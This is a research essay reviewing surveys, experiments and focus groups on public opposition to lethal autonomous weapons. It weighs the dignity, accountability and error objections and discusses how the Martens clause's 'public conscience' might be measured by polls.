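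Other opponents argued that being killed by a machine violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They said that a person can grasp what a life is worth and decide to take it, while a machine only processes its target as data. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued that "justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes". Horowitz replies that this romanticises war. The British army suffered nearly 60,000 casualties on the first day of the Battle of the Somme, mostly at the hands of people who never considered them as individuals, and it is hard to see why a quick death from a robot's bullet is worse than burning to death in an air raid that humans ordered. An opponent can answer that one indignity does not excuse another, but would then have to explain why the objection does not also rule out artillery. The International Committee of the Red Cross still took the objection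 seriously, writing in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) that concerns about dignity, human agency and responsibility might together rule out autonomous weapons aimed at people.

The last of the main objections was that autonomous weapons would make wars easier to start. A government that can fight without risking its own soldiers has less reason to hesitate, and its voters have less reason to stop it. People said the same of artillery and bombers, and it also applies to remotely piloted drones, so the objection is hardly specific to autonomy, though it may still be right. Asaro (2015) gave the UN talks a version that recalls the Cold War in *ICRAC second statement on Overarching Issues, 2015 CCW Expert Meeting*, arguing that autonomous weapons would offer new ways to mount a mass attack on strategically important sites and so raise the risk of pre-emptive strikes, including nuclear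 ones.

Better engineering could eventually resolve the worry about error, and better rules could resolve part of the worry about responsibility. Neither would satisfy someone who holds the dignity objection, a form of principled opposition. Principled opposition means rejecting the idea of machines deciding to kill, regardless of the results. The number of people who held this view mattered legally as well as politically, because of a sentence a Russian diplomat had proposed in 1899.

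### The Martens clause

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, great powers and smaller states could not agree on how much authority an occupying army should have over the local population. Fyodor Martens broke the deadlock with a clause saying that, in cases the treaty did not cover, people would keep the protection of international law as it results from established custom, "the laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the public conscience". Negotiators later put versions of the Martens clause into the Geneva Conventions and most treaties that ban weapons.

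In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch argued that the Martens clause applied to autonomous weapons because no treaty dealt with them specifically, so governments had to consider whether the weapons offended the public conscience. The organisation had only anecdotal evidence that they did. It conceded that there was no consensus, but wrote of "a large number for whom the idea is shocking and unacceptable", a share of the public that a poll could estimate.

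How much legal weight that percentage would have depends on how one reads the clause. In a 2018 report, Human Rights Watch set out three readings:

- On the narrow reading, the clause only reminds states that customary law still applies where a treaty is silent. An opinion poll then has no legal force.
- On the broad reading, humanity and public conscience are legal standards in their own right, and a weapon that violates either is unlawful. Widespread moral revulsion could then be enough to condemn a weapon.
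- The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle view, in which the two standards guide the interpretation of rules whose meaning is in doubt. Public feeling could then tip an uncertain case.

Human Rights Watch objects to the narrow reading because it makes the words about humanity and conscience redundant. That is a reasonable point about drafting, but diplomats who need a compromise sometimes agree on words that have little legal effect.

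Even on the broad reading, public opinion may not be the same as public conscience. When governments met in Geneva in 2014, opponents of a ban argued that opinion is fickle, divided, easy to manipulate and possibly driven by self-interest or hype, according to an article on the politics website Good Authority. Asaro, who supported a ban, agreed that the two differ, since majorities sometimes want to treat minorities unjustly. He thought a survey could serve as evidence of conscience only if it connected people's answers to their moral values. By that standard, researchers had to find out why people opposed the weapons as well as how many did.

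### Carpenter's survey of 2013

For *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter (2013) asked 1,000 Americans two questions in May 2013 through the polling company YouGov. YouGov matched the sample on characteristics including age, race, income, education, politics and military status. In the first question, Carpenter explained that humans pilot drones remotely but that several countries were developing robotic weapons that could "independently make targeting and firing decisions without a human in the loop", and asked how people felt about the trend towards using completely autonomous weapons in war.

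Fifty-five percent opposed the trend, 26 percent favoured it and 18 percent were not sure, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. Opponents also felt more strongly, with 39 percent of the whole sample strongly opposed and 10 percent strongly in favour. The second question described a campaign for a treaty that would require human involvement in every decision to take a human life. Fifty-three percent supported the campaign, 19 percent opposed it, and 28 percent were not sure.

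Critics had accused campaigners of frightening people with the phrase "killer robots", so Carpenter tested the wording. She asked half the respondents about "lethal robots" and the other half about "robotic weapons". She also named the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to some and described it neutrally to others. The answers hardly differed, and Carpenter concluded that people fear the idea rather than the label. But the test was mild. Millar and Moon point out in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance* that "killer" appeared only in the name of a campaign and that "lethal" can be a fairly neutral word.

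The answers from military respondents attracted attention because supporters of the weapons often said they wanted to protect the troops. According to the University of Massachusetts release, *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), 73 percent of active-duty respondents opposed the weapons and 65 percent strongly opposed them. Opposition was 63 percent among veterans and 62 percent among people with family in the military.

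These figures are much less certain than the national one. Active-duty troops make up well under 1 percent of American adults, so a representative sample of 1,000 would include fewer than ten of them. With ten respondents, the margin of error on a figure of 73 percent would be nearly 30 points. Veterans were somewhat under a tenth of adults, so their margin would be about 10 points, which is more than the gap between them and the public as a whole. The survey is decent evidence that veterans did not favour the weapons, but it does little to show that soldiers opposed them more than civilians did.

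Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers in their own words. After sorting about half of the comments, she found that opponents most often said machines cannot match human judgement of a situation. Many also mentioned conscience, empathy, accountability or harm to civilians. One active-duty respondent wrote, "Humans are the moral check on military actions." Others feared malfunctions, hackers or a future tyrant, and some simply called the idea terrifying or sick. Very few expected a robot uprising. Supporters nearly always wrote about American lives and security, and almost none made Arkin's argument that machines might commit fewer war crimes.

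Carpenter read many of the "not sure" comments as a preference for caution, and some were plainly negative. One person who wanted more information expected "too much room for error. Or the terminator in real life". But comments like this express unease, not a settled view, so it would be a mistake to count all 18 percent who were not sure as opponents.

Some respondents also worried about losing human control over machines that can kill, which is close to the fear that nobody could stop them. But Carpenter's question ruled out only a human in the loop, so some of the 55 percent may have pictured a weapon that an operator could still stop.

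### Autonomous weapons compared with remote control

In 2015 researchers at the University of British Columbia asked people to choose between autonomous and remotely operated weapons. In Open Roboethics initiative's *The Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015), 71 percent of respondents said they would not support using autonomous weapons over remotely operated ones if their country went to war. Asked which kind they would rather be attacked by, 60 percent chose remotely operated weapons and 11 percent or fewer chose autonomous ones. Both questions compared two kinds of weapon, so a general dislike of weapons cannot explain the preference.

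Two-thirds of respondents wanted an international ban on every type of autonomous weapon, on land, at sea and in the air, and 56 percent said that nobody should develop or use them. The most common reason for rejecting the weapons, chosen from a list by 34 percent, was that humans should always make life-and-death decisions. Asked for the main reason to support the weapons, 32 percent said there was no valid reason, and 18 percent chose protecting soldiers from physical harm.

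These percentages do not describe world opinion. The 1,002 respondents came from 54 countries, but more than a third lived in the United States or Canada, and all had chosen to take an online survey open to anyone. Despite the headline of Robohub's *Global majority want autonomous weapons banned* (2015), the organisers acknowledged in the article that they did not have representative samples of the countries. They were more careful at the UN meeting, where they told diplomats that a single survey could not measure the public conscience, according to Robohub's *Open Roboethics initiative delivers statement to United Nations CCW* (2015). Later Ipsos polls with larger samples also found majorities opposed to autonomous weapons, including 61 percent across 26 countries in Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots* (2019).

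An earlier study by Moon and two colleagues, described by Millar and Moon, suggests that people also reason differently about the two kinds of weapon. The researchers asked participants about arming the remotely controlled Predator drone and then about developing one that would choose its own targets. Participants who accepted the first for practical reasons, such as pilots' safety, often rejected the second on principle, because they thought humans should always make life-and-death decisions. However, the question about remote control always came first, and its introduction mentioned pilots' safety, which may have made people think of practical benefits.

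### Horowitz's experiment

Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who later studied automated nuclear threats with Schwartz, thought answers like those in Carpenter's survey were only a starting point. Most people know little about autonomous weapons, and in a real crisis they would hear politicians argue for or against using them. In 2015 he ran survey experiments to see how much such arguments might matter, and he published the results in *Research & Politics* in 2016.

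People in one group read a description much like Carpenter's and said whether they approved of the United States developing autonomous weapons; 48 percent were opposed, 38 percent were in favour and 15 percent were unsure. Other groups read the same description with a scenario added. In two versions, the weapons would protect American personnel on ships and bases from attack, either more effectively than any alternative or no more effectively. In two others, the weapons would be used for attack, again either more effectively than other options or not.

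Support was significantly higher when the weapons protected US troops and outperformed the alternatives. It also rose when people learned that rivals had them. Horowitz said in a lecture that moral qualms "go away" if "adversaries were already developing and deploying the technology", according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*. In a later experiment, part of a survey of 2,500 Americans in *AI on the Battlefield?*, support for lethal AI weapons also rose when people read that rivals or allies were developing them. An ally's weapon is hardly a threat, so fear of an enemy may not fully explain the increase. Some people may find a weapon more acceptable once other countries treat it as normal.

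Horowitz concluded that public opposition to autonomous weapons is "contextual", and that it was therefore too early to claim that this opposition puts the weapons in violation of the Martens clause.

### Carpenter and Horowitz in 2016

Asaro had already objected in April 2015, when Horowitz presented some of this work at the UN talks, that the scenarios mixed people's wish to protect soldiers with their opinion of autonomy. Carpenter made a fuller case in March 2016 on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international affairs. She argued that Horowitz had led his respondents by asking them to assume that the weapons were useful, while no group read about robots that malfunctioned or slaughtered civilians. She wrote that he would have been the first to complain if she had used only frightening scenarios. She compared his method to asking people whether they approve of torture when there is a ticking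 bomb and torture is guaranteed to work. More people will say yes, but that does not show that they have no moral objection to torture.

Carpenter also thought that Horowitz had measured the wrong thing. She argued that conscience restrains people from doing what is useful, so researchers cannot study it with questions that mention only usefulness. She had asked a plain question and let people explain their answers. She added that half of Horowitz's respondents remained strongly opposed even after reading his favourable scenarios. That figure is puzzling, because only 48 percent of the group with no scenario were opposed at all, and it can hardly be true of the groups in which support rose most.

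Horowitz replied on the same blog a week later. He wrote that he had tested only whether context changes opinion, which it did, and had not claimed to measure the public conscience. Not all of his scenarios favoured autonomous weapons, since some groups read that they were no more effective than other weapons. He had left out scenarios in which they were worse because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them without any prompting, and he expected such scenarios to increase the opposition. He also doubted that any question is neutral. A question without context, he argued, mixes dislike of autonomy with dislike of weapons, and people often struggle to put moral feelings into words.

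In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, a longer version of the reply, Horowitz questioned whether conscience excludes weighing costs and benefits, since somebody who accepts a weapon because it will save lives may be making a moral judgement. Carpenter answered in the comments that the laws of war already let commanders weigh military necessity and include conscience as a counterweight. She thought Horowitz had asked people to turn off their consciences long enough to answer his questions.

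Carpenter's survey is a better guide than Horowitz's to what Americans thought in 2013 when nobody was trying to persuade them, because her sample was closer to the national population. Horowitz used a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to recruit. Many opponents in Carpenter's survey gave moral reasons in their comments, but the comments do not show how firmly they held those reasons. A person can sincerely write that only humans should decide to kill and still change their mind when an enemy fields such a weapon.

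Horowitz's experiment is better evidence about change, since random assignment makes the groups comparable even in an unrepresentative sample. It shows that some of the opposition depended on beliefs about usefulness, but not how much of the rest was principled, since respondents who still said no may have objected to machines killing or doubted that the weapons would work as promised. The experiment also shares a weakness that Horowitz found in plain questions: someone who would approve of any effective means of protecting troops would approve of an autonomous weapon too. He had no comparison group that read the same scenario about a remotely operated weapon.

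Each of them was partly right about the legal dispute. Horowitz had good reason to warn against speaking for the conscience of humanity on the basis of a few, mostly American surveys. But people can hold a principle and still make exceptions under pressure, so his results could not show that the Martens clause argument was wrong.

### Emotive and human-like wording

Millar and Moon thought that many surveys on military robots measured people's feelings about the enemy instead of their views on the weapon. For example, a person who badly wants to stop terrorists may say yes when asked whether the government should use "phased cyclotrons", a meaningless made-up term, to guard against terrorism. In 2012 a poll for the Washington Post and ABC News asked Americans about drone strikes on terrorist suspects, and the newspaper later reported that the public "loves drones". Millar and Moon suggest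 that the public loved eliminating terrorist suspects rather than the drones themselves.

Words such as "terrorist" may also make people angry, and anger changes moral judgement. In one experiment that Millar and Moon cite, people watched a video of a bully beating up a teenager and then judged an unrelated case in which someone's negligence had caused an injury. They wanted a harsher punishment than people who had first watched abstract shapes. A question about enemies who threaten American soldiers might similarly make people want revenge, and so approve of whatever weapon the question describes.

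Describing a robot in human terms could also affect survey answers. The researcher Kate Darling asked people to crush a small bug-like robot with a mallet. Those who had heard that it had a name and liked to play hesitated significantly longer than those who had heard no story. Millar and Moon therefore warn against calling a weapon a "guardian" or "protector", which may create sympathy for it, and against asking about human soldiers just before asking about robots. By this standard, Horowitz's scenarios about protecting troops are suspect, while Carpenter's questions and the Open Roboethics survey do well. However, Moon had led the design of the Open Roboethics survey and Millar its analysis, so they were not neutral judges of it.

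Questions that give no scenario are also risky, because people who know nothing about the weapons may picture the killer robot from the films. Millar and Moon call this "Terminator bias". They recommend explaining what the weapon does and asking about features that set it apart from other weapons, such as its ability to find and kill a target without a person making the decision.

They had no direct evidence that emotive or human-like wording had distorted any of these polls, and they called for research to find out. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that gives some reason to doubt one of their concerns. Support for autonomous weapons did not differ significantly between people who read about a terrorist enemy and those who read about an aggressive state.

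## 2017 to 2023: international polls and experiments on why people object

### Three polls by Ipsos

Carpenter and Horowitz had debated American opinion, but a treaty would need support from many other countries. Between 2017 and 2020, Ipsos asked people in most large countries about autonomous weapons. In all three of its online polls, more than half of respondents opposed using them in war.

| Poll | Countries | Adults | Oppose | Support | Unsure |
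|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 23 | 11,500 | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| December 2018 | 26 | 18,795 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| December 2020 | 28 | 20,505 | 61% or 62% | 21% | 17% |

Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) gives the last poll's figure as 61 percent, while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Opposition to killer robots remains strong* gives it as 62.

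Ipsos' release on the 2017 poll, *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*, names no outside client. Human Rights Watch commissioned the 2018 poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and the campaign commissioned the 2020 one. Both groups wanted a ban, so the wording of the questions matters. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (Ipsos, 2019) reports that people first read that the UN was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that could choose their own targets and attack them "without human intervention". They then read that such weapons differ from current drones, "where humans select and attack targets", and said how they felt "about the use of such lethal autonomous weapons systems in war".

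This description is fair, although mentioning a UN review may suggest that something is wrong with the weapons. A bigger problem is that "without human intervention" can mean either that nobody approves the attack or that nobody can call it off. Respondents who would accept an autonomous weapon with a reliable abort command had no way to say so.

In 2018 opposition to autonomous weapons was highest in Turkey (78 percent), South Korea and Hungary (both 74 percent). It was lowest in India, where 37 percent opposed the weapons and 50 percent supported them. Israelis split evenly, at 41 percent each. Majorities opposed the weapons in 22 of the 26 countries, though the majorities were narrow in the United States (52 percent) and Great Britain (54 percent). In 2020 opposition was highest in Sweden, at 76 percent, and India was the only country with more supporters than opponents. Ipsos warns that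 its 2018 samples in ten countries, including India and Turkey, were richer and better connected than the general population, so the highest and lowest figures for that year are among the less reliable.

### Did opposition rise?

Human Rights Watch read the increase from 56 to 61 percent as a sign that public sentiment was "hardening". Ipsos added Colombia, Israel and the Netherlands in 2018, but the average for that year is still 61 percent without them, so the new countries do not explain the increase.

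The increase varied widely between countries. Opposition rose in 14 of the 23 countries that Ipsos polled both times, though in some of them by less than the margin of error. It rose 24 points in China and 21 in Turkey, which together account for about two points of the five-point overall increase, and fell 10 points in Russia. Changes that large over two years could reflect real shifts in opinion or changes in the make-up of the online panels. The question's wording may also have changed. Human Rights Watch reports that Ipsos slightly revised it after 2017, but Ipsos' 2021 release gives the same text for all three polls.

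Opposition did not increase between 2018 and 2020. In the 26 countries covered by both the 2018 and 2020 polls, it averaged about 61 percent each time, so the campaign's figure of 62 percent reflects rounding and the addition of two new countries. Ipsos also raised its upper age limit from 64 to 74 in 2020, which may have pushed the average up a little, because opposition was 69 percent among people aged 50 to 74 and 54 percent among those under 35. The polls are good evidence of a steady majority from 2018 to 2020, but weaker evidence that the majority had grown before that.

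A larger majority supported a treaty. In October 2019 YouGov, also working for the campaign, asked people in ten European countries whether their government should work towards an international ban, and 73 percent said yes (Human Rights Watch 2019). None of the ten governments was working for a new treaty at the time.

### The reasons opponents chose

In 2018 Ipsos showed opponents of autonomous weapons a list of concerns and let them choose as many as they liked. Sixty-six percent chose the statement that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill". Fifty-four percent chose "unaccountable", 45 percent technical failures, 21 percent illegality and 10 percent cost. The 2020 answers were similar.

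Since 61 percent of respondents opposed the weapons, about 40 percent of everyone polled both opposed them and chose "moral line" as a reason. Some of these people may not object on principle. Opponents chose about two reasons each on average, and the poll does not show which mattered more. A person who chose both "moral line" and "technical failures" might drop the objection if the failures stopped. Agreeing with a ready-made moral statement is also easier than coming up with one.

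The mix of reasons varied a lot between countries. In Hungary, 81 percent of opponents chose the moral objection, compared with 54 percent in Turkey and Brazil. Technical failures worried 65 percent of Australian opponents but only 17 percent of Turkish ones. The list of reasons offered to respondents left out the fear that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, so the largest polls on killer robots do not show how common that fear was.

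They also did not mention what other countries were doing. In August 2018 Brookings, a Washington think tank, asked 2,000 American internet users, "Should AI technologies be developed for warfare?" Thirty percent said yes, 39 percent said no and 32 percent didn't know. It then repeated the question with the condition "if we know adversaries already are developing them", and 45 percent said yes, 25 percent said no and 30 percent didn't know. The share answering "definitely no" fell from 27 to 16 percent.

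Horowitz found a similar effect in 2015 when people read that rivals had autonomous weapons. The Brookings question was much broader, because AI for warfare could include software that plans fuel deliveries. People also answered both versions in sequence, so the added condition stood out, and some may have felt that it called for a different answer. Still, roughly a third of the opposition disappeared when the question mentioned adversaries, even though it did not describe the technology as safer or easier to control.

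### Did people learn the fear from films?

Supporters of autonomous weapons explained the polls by saying that campaigners and Hollywood had frightened people. Carpenter's 2013 survey had already found that the words "killer robots" made little difference to people's answers. *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, a 2018 study by Carpenter and the political scientist Kevin Young, examined the role of films.

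Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half answered them afterwards. If a reminder of the Terminator makes people afraid, the first group should have been more hostile to the weapons. Young and Carpenter report on Good Authority that they found no significant difference in the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed autonomous weapons more than others did, and their opposition was significantly stronger if the film questions came first.

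The effect on these fans can be attributed to the reminder because it was assigned at random. The link between watching the films and opposing the weapons is harder to interpret, because people choose what they watch, and those who already worry about technology may enjoy stories about it going wrong. Young and Carpenter conclude that films have little influence on the general public, but a reminder in a questionnaire is a weak test of that. Nearly everyone in the sample had grown up in a country where the Terminator was a household name, so a few questions about films could not add much to what they already pictured. The experiment is still evidence against the narrower claim that campaigners created the opposition by using a frightening name.

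### The colonel and the computer

The fear may come more from how people think about machines in general than from films or slogans. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, the psychologists Bigman and Gray (2018) tested whether people mind a machine making a life-and-death decision even when a human would make the same decision with the same result. They ran experiments on driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes, with participants from the United States and Canada recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

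In the military scenario, an American drone over Baghdad spots a man who looks like a known terrorist, hiding in a crowded suburb. Half the participants read that Colonel Jones decides to fire a missile, and half that a computer system called CompNet decides. The missile misses the terrorist and kills four children on their way to school. Participants then rated how acceptable it was for the colonel or the computer to make such decisions, on a scale from 1 to 5. The colonel scored 2.97 and the computer 1.69, a difference larger than the typical spread of answers within either group.

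The story described the colonel as compassionate and the computer as lacking compassion, which might have tilted the answers. Bigman and Gray repeated the experiment without those descriptions and got 2.77 for the colonel and 1.65 for the computer. In another version, some participants read that the strike succeeded, killing the terrorist and causing only minor injuries to bystanders. Over both outcomes, the colonel averaged 3.53 and the computer 1.90. Success made the decision more acceptable for both but did not significantly narrow the gap between them, so people were not objecting only because they expected the machine to do worse.

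Bigman and Gray thought people objected because machines seem to lack a complete mind. Psychologists divide perceived minds into agency, the capacity to think and plan, and experience, the capacity to feel pain, fear or compassion. Participants rated the computer, CompNet, 2.50 out of 5 for agency and 1.10 for experience, barely above the lowest possible score. They rated the colonel 3.99 for agency and 3.30 for experience. When the researchers controlled for these ratings, about four-fifths of the gap in acceptability disappeared.

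This does not prove that the machine's perceived lack of mind caused the objection. People who dislike the idea of CompNet may rate it low on everything. Bigman and Gray tested the explanation more directly by changing how much mind a machine seemed to have. In a medical scenario, participants heard a computer speak either in a flat voice or in an emotional voice that claimed to have feelings. The emotional voice raised the computer's score for experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but it did not make the decision significantly more acceptable. Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine with feelings may also be creepy, which would cancel out the benefit. That is possible, but a simpler conclusion is that a warmer manner does not make people trust a machine with lives.

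Two other changes worked better, again in a medical story about risky surgery on an injured child. When 100 people chose who should decide, 4 chose the computer, 32 the doctor, and 64 the doctor with advice from the computer. Most people were happy to have the machine involved as long as a human made the decision. Armed forces call this arrangement a human in the loop, though the participants presumably imagined a doctor who would think about the advice rather than approve it automatically.

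The other change was to make the machine better than the human. When the doctor and the computer both had a success rate of 75 percent, only 7 percent of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95 percent, 72 percent chose it. The higher rate had this effect only when people compared the two directly. In another experiment, each participant read about either the doctor or the computer, was told the average success rate for doctors, and rated only the one they had read about. A higher success rate then made no significant difference to the ratings, and a computer with a 95 percent success rate scored slightly lower than a doctor with 75 percent.

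People usually hear about military AI the way the second experiment presented it. A news report describes one strike by one weapon without comparing it to the strike a human pilot would have carried out. So even if autonomous weapons turned out to be more accurate, the public might not give them much credit for it.

### Accidents, responsibility and dignity

In *Algorithmic Aversion*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) used a sample of 999 Americans in June 2022 to compare three objections that campaigners made to autonomous weapons: that machines will hit the wrong people, that nobody will be responsible, and that being killed by a machine violates human dignity. Bigman and Gray had not tried to separate these objections.

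Participants read about a UN-mandated force fighting the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force has learned of a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander can attack with a remote-controlled drone, whose pilot chooses the target, or an autonomous drone, whose program chooses it. Participants had to pick one of the two. Both drones keep the troops out of danger, so nobody could choose the autonomous one merely to protect soldiers, which avoids the weakness in Horowitz's scenarios.

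With no further information, 7 percent of people chose the autonomous drone. Other groups read figures, said to come from previous operations, on how likely each drone was to mistake civilians for insurgents. The researchers report the differences as odds ratios. The odds are the share of people who chose the autonomous drone divided by the share who did not, so an odds ratio of 2 means the odds doubled. Apart from the 7 percent, the percentages below are approximate conversions from the published ratios.

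| Risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents | Odds ratio compared with the row above | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| No information | – | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.0 | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the remote-controlled drone | 10.2 | about 60% |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | 1.2 (not significant) | about 65% |

Telling people that the risks were equal doubled the odds, which suggests that some had assumed the autonomous drone was more dangerous. A separate survey of 300 Americans confirmed this, with respondents guessing on average that the autonomous drone had a 55 percent chance of hitting the wrong target, compared with 37 percent for the remote-controlled one.

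Support for the autonomous weapon then rose from a small minority to a majority when it was modestly more accurate than the human pilot. A much bigger advantage in accuracy persuaded hardly anyone else, and about a third of participants still preferred the pilot even though more civilians would probably die. Some of them may not have believed the figures. The rest come closest to what principled opposition would look like in an experiment, and they are a smaller group than the two-thirds of opponents who told Ipsos that the weapons cross a moral line.

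Nearly nine in ten people still wanted the pilot when the risks were equal, so differences in risk did not fully explain their preference. In their written answers, many participants said a person would be better at recognising civilians, and some wanted a human to make the decision. One wrote that if a drone kills people, "it needs to be done by human hands".

To test the worry about responsibility, the researchers told one group that the risks were equal and that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians. This group was no more likely to choose the autonomous drone than the group that read only about equal risks. In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 percent said it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but those who said so were not significantly less likely to choose it.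 Sparrow's argument about the responsibility gap is one of the most prominent in the academic debate, but it seems to have had little influence on this choice. The sentence about accountable officers may also not have convinced people that any officer would be punished.

To measure concern for dignity, Rosendorf and colleagues surveyed 836 of the participants again a month later. They asked how far people agreed that even terrorists deserve dignity and that only humans should be allowed to kill other humans, and whether a machine that carried out executions would violate prisoners' dignity more than existing methods. People who showed more concern for dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. The link was weaker when the autonomous drone was more accurate, so some people seem to have put their concern aside to spare civilians. In the survey of 1,037, 71 percent saw no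 difference in dignity between being killed by one drone and being killed by the other, though 41 percent thought that killing by a computer program was less ethical.

The researchers conclude that fear of accidents has the strongest association with people's attitudes. The comparison was slightly uneven, because they could randomly vary the risk but not a person's belief in dignity, and a figure for civilian deaths is more striking than a sentence about command responsibility. The dignity score is also partly circular, because agreeing that only humans should kill humans is almost the same as opposing autonomous weapons. The experiment does establish that many Americans will change their choice when they learn that the machine makes fewer mistakes, and the Peace Research Center Prague reports that people in Brazil, Germany and China later reacted similarly to such information.

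The design probably made the change look larger than it would be in practice. Like Bigman and Gray's participants who chose between a doctor and a computer, these people saw both options side by side, with a risk for each. Real figures on civilian casualties come late, if at all, and governments and their critics dispute them. Participants also weren't told whether the commander could call off the autonomous drone after launch, which may have concerned some of the 93 percent who rejected it at first.

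### Four types of reaction

A person can feel strongly that autonomous weapons are immoral and still change their mind when the results change. Horowitz and the political scientist Sarah Maxey built a theory around this possibility. Horowitz and Maxey (2020), in *Morally Opposed*, a draft paper, named four types of reaction to a new military technology. In the version published six years later, *Morally opposed* (2026), they separated reactions by two questions: whether the person holds the view as a moral conviction, and whether the concern is with the technology itself or with its outcomes. Put together, the names and the questions give roughly these types:

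- **Operational outcome.** The person wants to know whether the weapon works and has no strong moral feelings about it. Evidence that it wins battles or protects troops could bring such a person round.
- **Moral outcome.** The person has a moral conviction, but it concerns results such as civilian deaths. If the machine killed fewer civilians, the same conviction could become a reason to support it.
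- **Moral instinct.** The person believes that a machine should never decide to kill. No test of its accuracy has any bearing on that belief.
- **Technology sceptic.** The person distrusts the technology itself, without a strong moral conviction. Such distrust might fade as the technology becomes familiar, or grow after an accident.

On this theory, opinion should be most stable among people with a moral instinct and least stable among those who care about operational outcomes. Horowitz and Maxey tested the categories in two rounds of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large American survey. They found that moral conviction was common, but opponents' reasons varied widely and some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians.

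Ipsos found that most opponents gave a moral reason, while Rosendorf and colleagues found that many people switched to the machine once it was more accurate. Both findings can be true if much of the moral objection is about civilian deaths. A poll can't predict how many people will still oppose the weapons after ten years of use if it asks only whether they oppose them or only whether they have moral reasons.

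### How nuclear weapons compare

Dislike of nuclear weapons appears to be harder to shift. For *Too brutal for war* (2026), Allison, Herzog and Sukin asked 1,046 American adults in January 2023 to judge possible American strikes on a Chinese or Russian weapons factory during a conflict with Japan. Each participant saw ten pairs of strikes, rated each strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval), and chose one from every pair. A computer randomly varied the country, the weapon (one of six kinds), the chance of success (65 or 95 percent), and whether the strike would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people. The roughly 20,000 ratings let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered with the others held constant.

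Nuclear strikes scored lowest, 0.91 points below a conventional strike with the same chance of success and the same death toll. Biological weapons lowered a strike's score by 0.76 points, chemical weapons by 0.73 and cluster munitions by 0.24. Cyber attacks did about as well as conventional weapons or slightly better. When people had to choose, they picked the nuclear strike about a third of the time.

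Allison and colleagues describe casualties as the strongest influence on support, and 71 percent of participants said the number of deaths was very important to them. But raising the toll from "some" to "a massive amount of" people lowered approval by 0.57 points, a smaller drop than making the weapon nuclear caused. Participants expected China to retaliate after almost any strike, and slightly more often after a biological attack than after a nuclear one, so fear of a counter-attack does not explain the ranking of weapons. People reacted to the kind of weapon as well as to the expected number of deaths, as Slovic's work on dread risk would predict.

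A higher chance of success did little to overcome the aversion to nuclear weapons. Participants chose a non-nuclear strike with a 65 percent chance of success over a nuclear strike with a 95 percent chance 76 percent of the time. In the experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues, by contrast, a modest improvement in accuracy led most people to choose the autonomous drone. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the benefit was destroying a factory in one experiment and sparing civilians in the other, but they suggest that Americans object more firmly to nuclear weapons than to autonomous ones.

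Autonomous weapons were not among the six kinds, so they were not ranked, and Allison and colleagues leave them to future research. Participants also did not have to judge the combination that the British focus group feared, a nuclear weapon that a machine might launch, because in every scenario the military was considering the strike.

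## 2022 to 2024: what British focus groups feared about AI in defence

People in a focus group can raise any worry, not just those on a poll's fixed list. Hadlington and colleagues ran four focus groups in Britain in May 2022, about three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The remark about a nuclear bomb that nobody can stop "once it's set" comes from one of these groups.

### Four online discussions

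The researchers, most of them psychologists at Nottingham Trent University, invited people from their department's lists of research volunteers and advertised on Twitter, Facebook and Instagram. They grouped the volunteers by age so that people would feel comfortable talking. Each group met on Microsoft Teams for about an hour with two researchers present, and participants received a £10 voucher.

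Hadlington and colleagues report 20 participants, but the rows of their table add up to 21: seven people aged 18 to 30, five aged 31 to 40, six aged 51 to 60 and three aged 61 or over. Nobody aged 41 to 50 took part. The groups are numbered 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the researchers presumably planned a group for that age range but never ran it.

The researchers first asked about AI in general, then about what AI in defence might be, whether people would trust it and when its use would be acceptable. They studied the transcripts using thematic analysis, which looks for patterns of meaning in what people say. One researcher read the transcripts several times, labelled passages and sorted the labels into themes. A second added to the analysis, and two more checked the result. Starting without a list of expected themes, they found four: the role of humans in the system, the ethics of using AI in defence,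 trust in the machine versus trust in the organisation, and where people get their information.

Discussions like these can show which reasons occur to people and how they connect them, but not how common a fear is. Hadlington and colleagues don't report how many people expressed each view, and the numbers would mean little anyway in such a small group of volunteers.

### Errors, rogue systems and a bombed school

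The "once it's set" remark came from the group aged 51 to 60, whose members were children or young adults in 1983, the year of *WarGames* and of Petrov's false alarm. They may have applied an old fear to a new technology, though nobody asked them about that. But a participant aged between 31 and 40, too young to remember much of the Cold War, shared the fear, imagining a faulty system and concluding that "we've now inadvertently started a nuclear war based on a machine".

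The first person feared an attack that nobody could halt once it was under way. The second feared a war started because of wrong information, which could happen even if the people acting on it had full control of their weapons. An abort command would help with the first problem but not the second, which calls for better checks on the information.

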